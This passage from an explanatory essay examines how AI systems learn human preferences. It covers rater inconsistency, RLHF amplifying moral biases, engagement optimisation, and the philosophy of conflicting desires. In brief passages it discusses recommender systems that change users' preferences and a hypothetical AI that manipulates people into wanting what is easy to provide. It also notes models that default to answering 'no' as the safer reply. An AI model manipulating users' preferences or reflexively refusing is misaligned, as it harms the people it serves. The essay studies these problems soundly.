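Some of the correlation may therefore come from the scale rather than the raters. If lenient raters simply have more lenient views, filtering them out would replace one set of values with another. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

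Li and colleagues interpret the same ratings as evidence that people have different values. They found that AI models predicted harm ratings better when adapted to the individual rater. This improvement would be impossible if everyone were answering at random, though it could partly reflect how people tend to use the scale rather than their values. People in PluriHarms rated each request only once, so we can't tell from these data how closely their ratings would match if they rated the requests again.

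Repeating some items would be a cheap way to check whether people judge the same item consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that people don't just remember their answers. For a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 cost. Repeats alone wouldn't detect people who give the same biased answer every time.

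### Rating answers and comparing them

Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets suggest another test, of whether people who rate answers one at a time prefer the same ones as people who compare them. Bansal and colleagues ran this test in 2023 with answers from Alpaca-7B, an early and fairly weak chatbot. They treated the higher-rated answer in each pair as the preferred one. For 500 pairs, ratings and direct comparisons agreed only 40.6% of the time.

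Most of the disagreements were mild. In 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other didn't, which will often happen with a seven-point scale. The two methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of those where both picked a winner. Bansal and colleagues collected the ratings and comparisons independently, so this figure doesn't measure how often individuals reversed their preferences. People often disagreed with one another even when they used the same method.

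People's explanations suggest that the method did matter in some cases. In one pair, people comparing the answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. People rating each answer alone gave the denser one a low score, partly because they thought it hadn't followed the instructions. As with the two candidates for Congress, each method seems to have drawn attention to a different quality, and it isn't obvious which should count for more.

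Whether people rated or compared answers also affected which chatbot seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. They then measured the win rate, which is how often people preferred the selected answers to those of a reference model. When people compared answers directly, selecting with the comparison-trained model raised the original chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and selecting with the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated answers separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively. A developer who used only direct comparisons would have concluded that training on comparisons worked about twice as well, a difference that almost disappeared with ratings.

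### Biases that get stronger

In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to people and to several language models, and found that some biases were stronger in the models. One was omission bias, the preference for harm that results from doing nothing over harm that results from acting. People tend to have this bias, but the models had it more strongly and usually recommended doing nothing.

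Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no". A model might therefore advise someone against reporting a colleague if she asked whether to report him, but against staying silent if she asked whether to stay silent. This violates invariance as clearly as the disease problem does, but the models can't have simply copied it from people's answers to such dilemmas, since people didn't show this tendency.

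Cheung and her colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases. The training usually includes RLHF but also other steps, so their comparison doesn't show that inconsistent raters caused the biases.

RLHF could strengthen a bias even if the reward model predicted people's judgements perfectly. Suppose people prefer advice to do nothing 60% of the time. Its score will be 0.41 higher than that of advice to act, since ln(0.6/0.4) is 0.41. Developers usually train the chatbot to get high scores while penalising it for moving too far from the original model. If the original model gave each kind of advice half the time, the best trade-off is for the chatbot to recommend doing nothing with probability

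1 / (1 + e^(−0.41/τ))

where τ is the strength of the penalty. If τ is 1, the chatbot recommends doing nothing 60% of the time, like the people. If τ is 0.1, it does so 98% of the time. A slight tendency among the raters has become almost a fixed rule, because the training rewards the chatbot for giving the more popular answer, not for giving each answer as often as people prefer it.

This may explain the stronger omission bias, but Cheung and her colleagues didn't test it. The tendency to say "no" needs a different explanation. One possibility is that the models learned that "no" is usually the safer answer because developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may have different biases.

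### Time spent and time well spent

Social media platforms learn from what people do, such as what they click on and how long they stay. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan studied how this can go wrong. In their model, a user has both impulsive and considered preferences. The platform wants to give her what she would value on reflection, but it can observe only her engagement.

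In a simplified version, a woman deliberately decides whether to open an app. The first few posts are worth 2 each to her. After that, she scrolls on impulse, and each further post wastes time worth 1. The chance that she scrolls on to another of these time-wasting posts depends on how tempting the app is.

| Version of the app | Worthwhile posts | Chance of scrolling on | Average posts seen | Value to her |
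| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5 | 50% | 6 | 9 |
| More tempting | 5 | 80% | 9 | 6 |
| Very tempting | 5 | 90% | 14 | 1 |
| Better posts | 8 | 50% | 9 | 15 |

The platform sees the same engagement, nine posts, whether it makes the app more tempting or finds her better posts, but the first change makes her worse off and the second better off. If the platform keeps making the app more tempting, her engagement rises until her chance of scrolling on reaches about 91%. Beyond that, opening the app does her more harm than good, so she deletes it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* describes this pattern, in which engagement rises steadily until people go "cold turkey".

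The model explains how someone can spend hours on an app and regret it, but it assumes that her considered preferences are the right measure of her welfare. It also assumes that the two kinds of preference are separate, and the evidence for this from experiments on quick and considered judgements is mixed.

Platforms can also ask people what they want to see. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the two approaches in an audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They showed users posts that Twitter's algorithm had selected for engagement and posts from a feed that listed the newest first. The algorithm selected more posts that were angry or hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm chose.

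This is good evidence that engagement can differ from what people say they want, at least for political posts. But when Milli and her colleagues ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, users saw less angry and hostile content and may also have seen fewer posts from the other side. Someone who wants a calmer feed may also want to hear from people she disagrees with, and ranking posts by her ratings of each one might give her only the calmer feed.

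### Systems that change what people want

A platform can also change the preferences it is trying to learn. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems can't avoid this, because people form preferences partly through using things. They cite an experiment in which people who left Facebook before the 2018 American election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The experiment shows that using Facebook affects people's attitudes, but it doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of friends' posts.

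Suppose a video service can show a woman either a documentary or short clips every week for ten weeks. She values documentaries at 6 and clips at 5. But each week of clips makes her like clips more, by 1 point, until she values them at 9. The totals then depend on when her preferences count:

| Her preferences | Ten weeks of documentaries | Ten weeks of clips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 60 | 50 |
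| Week by week | 60 | 80 |
| At the end, after watching documentaries | 60 | 50 |
| At the end, after watching clips | 60 | 90 |

A service that maximises her enjoyment week by week will show her clips, although she would have chosen documentaries at the start. It doesn't need to intend to change her, because changing her increases the enjoyment it is maximising. Armstrong and Mindermann's machine, which might manipulate a person into wanting something easy to provide, had a similar incentive.

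It is hard to say whether the service has done anything wrong. She ends up glad she watched, whether it shows her clips or opera. If it had shown her opera and the numbers were the same, she would have acquired a taste for opera, and most people would call that education.

Kanwal and Tran build on work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who treat a person's preferences as part of the situation that an AI system's actions can change. Carroll and colleagues found that existing methods implicitly favour a person's preferences from different times. Inverse reinforcement learning favours those she had when she demonstrated what she wanted, RLHF favours her later evaluations, and recommender systems favour what engages her now. One cautious rule would be to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences she might have. Doing nothing always passes this test,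 and in practice it may often be the only option that does.

Kanwal and Tran therefore propose limits on how a system may influence people:

- It shouldn't increase the conflict between a person's immediate wants and her longer-term goals and values.
- She should still endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- It shouldn't change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
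- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

These ideas are more like a research programme than a working method. Kanwal and Tran report no experiments and do not settle how to measure preferences or where to set the limits.

Some of the limits also have problems in principle. The woman who watched clips endorses them when she looks back, so her endorsement can't show whether the service should have changed her. The limit on how much her preferences may change is meant to prevent this kind of manipulation, but it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Kanwal and Tran note that the right comparison depends on the setting. For a teaching system, it might be a human tutor rather than no teaching.

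Their formula for this limit also compares only a person's average preferences with and without the system. Suppose a news service is equally likely to push a moderate reader far to the left or far to the right. Her average position is still moderate, so the formula would show no influence, even though she is certain to end up at one extreme.

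## Which of a person's conflicting valuations should count?

Maria has smoked for twenty years. On Sunday evening she gives her cigarettes to her sister and asks her not to return them, whatever Maria says later. On Monday, after dinner, Maria asks for them back. She knows that smoking is dangerous, and she says truthfully that her evening cigarette is one of the best parts of her day. Her sister has to decide whether to return the cigarettes.

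A complete record of Maria's behaviour would contain both requests, but it wouldn't show which one her sister should follow. That is a normative question, about what someone ought to do, and people answer it differently. Some would correct Maria's mistakes and respect whatever preferences remain. Others would trust her considered judgement, or ask what she would want if better informed. A growing number think her sister shouldn't look for a single ranking.

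### Correcting mistakes

Some choices are plainly mistakes. American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be run over. Similarly, if Maria buys "light" cigarettes because she wrongly believes they are safer, her sister can ignore that choice when working out what Maria wants.

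Many behavioural economists hope to treat inconsistent choices in general this way, an approach the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. The economist works out which preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned without error, and judges policies by how well they satisfy those preferences.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; final version 2009), Bernheim and Rangel proposed one of the more cautious methods. They record each choice along with the circumstances that they think shouldn't affect what is good for the person, such as when she chose or how the options were presented. They then discard any choice in which she misunderstood what was on offer, for example because she had to read about it in a dark room. They rank x above y if, in the remaining choices, she never chooses y when x is available. If her choices conflict, they leave x and y unranked.

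This ranking can't contain a cycle. Suppose it put A above B, B above C and C above A, and she had to choose one of the three. She couldn't choose B with A available, C with B available, or A with C available, so at least one of the three rankings must be wrong. The headteacher with one scholarship preferred Clara to Anna when she compared only the two of them. But if she gives the scholarship to Anna when all three children apply, she has chosen Anna with Clara available, so the method no longer ranks Clara above Anna.

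The result for Maria depends on which of her requests count:

| Requests that count | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Sunday's and Monday's | Smoking and not smoking are unranked |
| Only Sunday's | Not smoking is better |
| Only Monday's | Smoking is better |

Bernheim and Rangel argue for discarding some choices like Monday's. They argued in 2004 that addictive drugs damage the way the brain predicts rewards. When an addict meets something she associates with the drug, such as the smell of smoke, her brain predicts the reward wrongly. Her choices at such moments rest on bad information, so they would go by choices she makes in other conditions, such as Sunday's.

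This is a good reason to keep the cigarettes if the smell of smoke prompted Maria's request on Monday and she then found the cigarette disappointing. It is a weaker reason if she enjoyed the cigarette as much as she expected, because then there is no obvious error to correct. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone can't show whether to trust a person's plan or their impulse, as with the woman who ordered salad in advance but took cake on the day. Maria was further from temptation on Sunday, but she may fully appreciate the pleasure of smoking only when it is close.

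Maria's sister might ask her which of her choices to respect, but Maria's answer would be another Sunday choice or another Monday choice, depending on the day she was asked. Her sister could then ask which of those answers to respect, and so on forever.

### Is there a consistent person underneath?

There may also be no consistent preferences left once the errors are removed. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists who "purify" preferences by removing errors treat each person as if she had an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them. Infante and colleagues don't claim that anyone believes this literally, but they think that purification makes no sense without some such assumption, and that psychology doesn't support the assumption.

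In one of their examples, an experiment on coffee mugs, students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it back. Other students, who could choose either a mug or money, valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. When someone pays more than she needs to for identical electricity, we can identify the mistake by comparing prices, because she presumably wants to pay less. We have no such measure of what a mug should be worth to a student.

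To test the idea of an inner agent, Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who tends to take cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect self-control, Einstein's intelligence and all the available information. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how bad it would be for him. But if his values don't settle how much health to give up for how much pleasure, he makes no mistake by following his inclination and taking whatever is at the front. A version of Maria with the same powers would know the risk of each cigarette and could stick to any decision, but she would still have to decide how much risk a pleasant evening is worth.

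A ranking that an imaginary perfect reasoner picks arbitrarily is poor evidence of what Maria wants, even if the reasoner has to pick one and keep to it to avoid a series of trades that leaves her worse off.

Even people who correct their own preferences have to decide which one to change. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. If nothing has a utility of 0, and he values a gamble by its average utility, the first preference requires

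u($500,000) > 0.1 × u($2.5 million) + 0.89 × u($500,000)

and therefore 0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.1 × u($2.5 million). The second preference requires exactly the opposite.

Savage wanted to obey his own theory, so he looked for a way to decide. He imagined both problems as lotteries with 100 tickets and noticed that his choice made a difference only if one of 11 tickets came up. He asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for 10 chances in 11 of winning $2.5 million. He wouldn't, so he reversed his second preference and said that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to this, but they point out that he could also have become consistent by reversing his first preference. He had trusted the version of the problem that he felt surest about. An economist who corrects someone else's preferences has to decide for her which one to reverse.

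Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a person's real preference without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets eating sweets, we can conclude that he would rather have fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in 'On the Econ within', answered that regret also depends on the situation. When Joe looks at his waistline, he regrets the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted missing it. Asking him which situation shows his true self doesn't help, because he may give a different answer in each. Similarly, on Sunday Maria regrets having smoked, and on Monday she regrets having given her cigarettes away.

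Maria may still be a better candidate for purification than Joe. Infante and colleagues allow that it is "perhaps reasonable" to describe drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit as having one far-sighted system and one automatic one. They object to describing everyone who changes their mind about a snack that way.

The best defence of Bernheim and Rangel seems to be Thoma's (2021) *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. Thoma agrees that most people have no complete hidden ranking, but she argues that their desires for things like health, pleasure and money can serve as the standard for identifying mistakes. A vegetarian with a sweet tooth who avoids mince pies because she mistakenly thinks they contain meat is failing to get what she wants, whether or not she has a complete ranking of puddings. Where a person's desires don't determine which option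 is better, Bernheim and Rangel are right to leave the options unranked. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, has also answered the criticisms, but Sugden (2021) maintains that most work of this kind relies on an inner rational agent.

Thoma defends the method by limiting what it is supposed to do. Maria's sister can correct what Maria believes about light cigarettes, but if Maria has no false beliefs and simply wants both health and pleasure, her sister can't use the method to decide what to do on Monday. The sister may have to act anyway, like a doctor treating an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers about which treatments she would want. Infante and colleagues suggest that such a doctor could adjust the answers to fit a workable model, much as an economist might assign one home to someone who has two. They object only if the doctor claims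 to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

### Trusting considered judgement

The evidence that deliberation in general brings out different values is weak, so the fact that Maria was calm on Sunday and craving a cigarette on Monday is not by itself a strong reason to favour what she valued on Sunday. But some immediate reactions may deserve less weight because of what causes them. Philosophers call arguments for discounting reactions on this basis debunking arguments.

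Messer, in *Cognitive Science, Moral Reasoning, and the Theological Suspicion of Ethics*, describes how Peter Singer and Joshua Greene combine evidence about evolution with brain studies to challenge some moral intuitions and support utilitarianism. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer argued that people recoil from pushing the man off the footbridge because our ancestors long lived in small groups where violence was always at close quarters. In his view, throwing a switch provokes no such reaction because nobody could kill that way until recently. Singer saw no moral importance in how long people have been able to kill in a particular way, so he concluded that the reaction shouldn't decide what we judge to be right.

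Greene also tested what triggers the reaction. In one experiment, 31% of people approved of pushing the man by hand, but 63% approved of using a distant switch to drop him through a trapdoor. If it makes no moral difference whether the killer uses his muscles, part of the horror at pushing the man is a response to something morally irrelevant.

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, argues that all such attempts face a dilemma. Dismissing an intuition because it is emotional or because it evolved is a bad inference. A parent's love for a child is both emotional and evolved, and our concern for saving more lives presumably has an evolutionary history too. The alternative is to dismiss the intuition because it responds to something morally irrelevant, but that requires a moral judgement about what is relevant. Brain scans cannot provide that judgement, and anyone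 who accepts it can reject the intuition without knowing which part of the brain produced it.

Greene replied in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010) and *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014). He accepts that the argument needs a moral premise but thinks it can be one that hardly anyone would dispute. The experiments are still necessary because people don't know they are responding to muscular force. Greene also compares intuitions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well for ordinary pictures but badly in unusual conditions. He thinks we should rely more on deliberate reasoning when a problem is new to us.

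This is a good answer for cases like the trapdoor, where almost everyone agrees on the premise. It doesn't help much when people disagree about what is relevant, which is when they most need to know which intuition to trust.

Maria's craving is easier to debunk than most intuitions. Nicotine acts on the brain's reward system and can make her want a cigarette even when she no longer enjoys it. But Maria does enjoy smoking. To discount that enjoyment, her sister would have to judge that pleasure from a drug doesn't count, and the facts about nicotine don't establish this. Sunday's decision may also have had a doubtful cause, such as a neighbour's remark about how old Maria looked.

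Harry Frankfurt gave a different reason for taking one of Maria's desires more seriously. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting not to act on that desire is a higher-order one. Frankfurt described three drug addicts with equally strong cravings. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain instead. The willing addict is happy to be addicted. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. An observer might see all three take the drug in the same way. Frankfurt thought the unwilling addict makes the desire to abstain more truly his own by siding with it.

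The philosopher Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that higher-order desires are still only desires, so it is unclear why they should have more authority. If Maria wants not to want cigarettes, she may also wish she worried less about her health, and there is no obvious place to stop. Higher-order desires can also come from bad influences. Someone who grew up believing that dancing is sinful may want to be rid of her desire to dance, but few of us would say the desire isn't really hers.

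In later work, Frankfurt replied that a person doesn't need an endless series of desires if she identifies with one of them wholeheartedly, meaning she has no remaining conflict about it and no wish to change. But this doesn't tell Maria's sister what to do if Maria is divided at every level. Her sister would have to find out how Maria feels on Monday. If Maria wishes she didn't want the cigarette even as she asks for it, she is an unwilling addict, and her sister has a good reason to refuse. If Maria is glad to want it and thinks Sunday's decision was silly, Frankfurt's theory gives that decision no special authority.

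### Asking what an ideal adviser would want

Maria might be wrong on both days, so her sister could ask what Maria would want if she knew more and reasoned better. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest in his condition. If he knew this, he would want himself to drink clear fluids. Railton proposes that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want.

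On this view, the informed version is an adviser rather than a model to copy. An ideal Maria with no cravings could just stop smoking. But she would know that the real Maria relapses whenever she stops suddenly, so she might advise nicotine patches and a gradual reduction over several months.

Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a similar standard for a very powerful AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would try to do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, an AI that knows the diamond is in box B should give him box B. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed with one another. Muehlhauser and Helm had this kind of proposal in mind when they recommended looking to what people would want under better conditions.

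One difficulty is that someone who knew everything might no longer care about the same things. Thoma supposes that if she had all the publicly available information, she would no longer want to read and learn, but this doesn't mean that reading is of no interest to her now. Railton can answer this example, because an adviser who remembers how ignorant Thoma is might well recommend books. But unless the adviser shares Thoma's basic concerns, it is unclear why Thoma should listen.

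Connie Rosati doubted that such an adviser could exist. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), she argued that full information about different lives would have to include what living them is like. Appreciating some of those lives takes a particular character. To appreciate a life of quiet religious devotion, Maria might need a faith that would prevent her from appreciating a life of parties. Living through one life could also change how she saw the next. So perhaps no single person could understand all the lives open to Maria, and anyone who did might be so unlike her that she would have no reason to share their view of what is good.

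A simple model shows how the same experiences, in a different order, could leave a person wanting different things. Suppose Maria starts out undecided about smoking, with a score of 0, where a positive score favours quitting and a negative one favours continuing. A week with lung patients raises her score by 4, and a week with contented old smokers lowers it by 4. But she is slow to change her mind, so an experience that goes against her current opinion has only half its usual effect. If she meets the patients first, she ends at 4 − 2 = 2 and wants to quit, but if she meets the smokers first, she ends at −4 + 2 = −2 and wants to go on smoking.

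In experiments by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the order in which philosophers read two dilemmas affected which principles they later accepted.

Joe Carlsmith explored this problem in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). To idealise someone, we have to decide what she should learn, in what order, and which changes to her personality would be improvements. Different decisions could lead to different values, and her present attitudes may not single out one set of decisions as correct. Carlsmith still sees reflection as a useful source of advice, but she may have to decide for herself which advice to take.

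A defender of idealisation can accept all this and count only the conclusions that every reasonable route would reach, much as Yudkowsky required agreement between people. If Maria could get the same pleasure from something less harmful, she would probably prefer it whichever route she took. Many routes may also favour quitting. In a 2004 study by Geoffrey Fong and colleagues, about 90% of smokers surveyed in four countries said they wouldn't have started if they had their lives again. But Maria already smokes, and some of those who regret starting may think that quitting now isn't worth the misery for them.

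Counting only shared conclusions also requires someone to judge which routes are reasonable. He could produce agreement by rejecting every route that ends with Maria smoking, but he would then be assuming that she shouldn't smoke.

### Doing without a single ranking

Maria's sister might make more progress by asking Maria for her reasons. Suppose Maria says she wants to quit because she hopes to see her grandchildren grow up, and wants to smoke because that is the only time of day when nobody bothers her. These reasons can be compatible even though her two requests conflict. Her sister could look after the children for half an hour every evening, and Maria might then want the cigarette less.

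Some AI researchers have tried to learn from reasons in a similar way. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, discuss a chatbot user who wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" A rater compared two polite answers saying that the chatbot didn't understand, and preferred the longer one. The rater explained that the shorter answer, which asked the user to rephrase the message in English, sounded snarky and dismissive. A developer who saw only the rater's choice might conclude instead that people like detailed answers.

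Bell and colleagues collected reasons like this one, as well as people's general statements about how AI should behave. They used a language model to turn the reasons and statements into principles, grouped similar principles and summarised each group. They kept the reason-based principles that best predicted people's preferences and the statement-based principles closest to what many people had said. Developers can train a chatbot to follow this list of principles, which researchers call a constitution. People preferred this constitution, both for themselves and for widespread use, to one that an earlier method had inferred from preferences alone. However, chatbots trained on the two constitutions performed about equally well on standard benchmarks.

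The result doesn't show how much the reasons helped, because the winning constitution also drew on the general statements. Bell and colleagues had found that those statements mentioned safety and fairness much more often than the reasons did. To compare the constitutions, the researchers still had to ask people which they preferred. Reasons can also mislead, since participants in the choice blindness experiments sincerely explained choices they hadn't made.

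Principles also conflict. On Monday, Maria's sister would have opposite advice to follow under "respect people's decisions" and "protect people's health". But people can at least see the conflict between written principles and argue about it, whereas a reward model combines everything into one score.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role and agreed on by the people it affects, rather than try to satisfy preferences as such. People already rely on such standards, so neither a shopkeeper nor Maria's doctor has to work out how much she values smoking overall. The shopkeeper may sell her cigarettes without asking whether she really wants them. The doctor should warn her about the risks and offer help with quitting, but shouldn't search her handbag for cigarettes.

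This is a promising way to limit what an AI system needs to know about a person. But whoever writes the standards has to decide when a patient's wishes should prevail over her health, and the people affected may disagree. There may also be no standard that clearly applies. A sister has no professional code, and a general-purpose assistant may have to act as shopkeeper, doctor and friend in a single conversation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that people also disagree about preferences, and can negotiate a standard without first agreeing on what is best for Maria.

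Ruth Chang would leave a choice to the person when the reasons don't settle it. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she argues that some choices are hard because the options are on a par (neither is better, but they aren't equal), and that more information won't help. Chang thinks a person can instead commit to one option, which gives her a new reason to pursue it. If quitting and smoking are on a par for Maria, she could become someone who doesn't smoke by committing to that life, while another person with the same reasons might rightly commit to smoking. In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang argues that AI systems should recognise hard choices and leave them to people.

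Smoking and quitting may not be on a par, since the risk of an early death may outweigh the pleasure. Even if they are, Maria may have committed herself on Sunday to quitting and on Monday to smoking. If her sister leaves the choice to Maria, she still won't know which day's choice to respect. Chang could say that a real commitment lasts longer than a day, but Maria's sister may not be able to tell on Sunday whether this one will.

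Robert Sugden's alternative to purification has a similar problem. He would judge policies by whether they give people more options, without asking which option is best for them. Infante and colleagues suggest that people who know their choices depend on the situation might still want others to respect those choices. But Maria gave her cigarettes away because she wanted fewer options on Monday. If her sister offers to keep them, Maria has an extra option on Sunday and one fewer on Monday, so counting options doesn't show whether she is better off.

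Maria and her sister could instead agree on a rule, such as that her sister will return the cigarettes only if Maria still wants them the next morning. This rule favours desires that last, so it isn't neutral between quitting and smoking. Maria may also agree to it on Sunday and reject it on Monday. But her sister doesn't have to decide which desire is the real one, and if Maria wants to keep smoking, she has to wait only one night.
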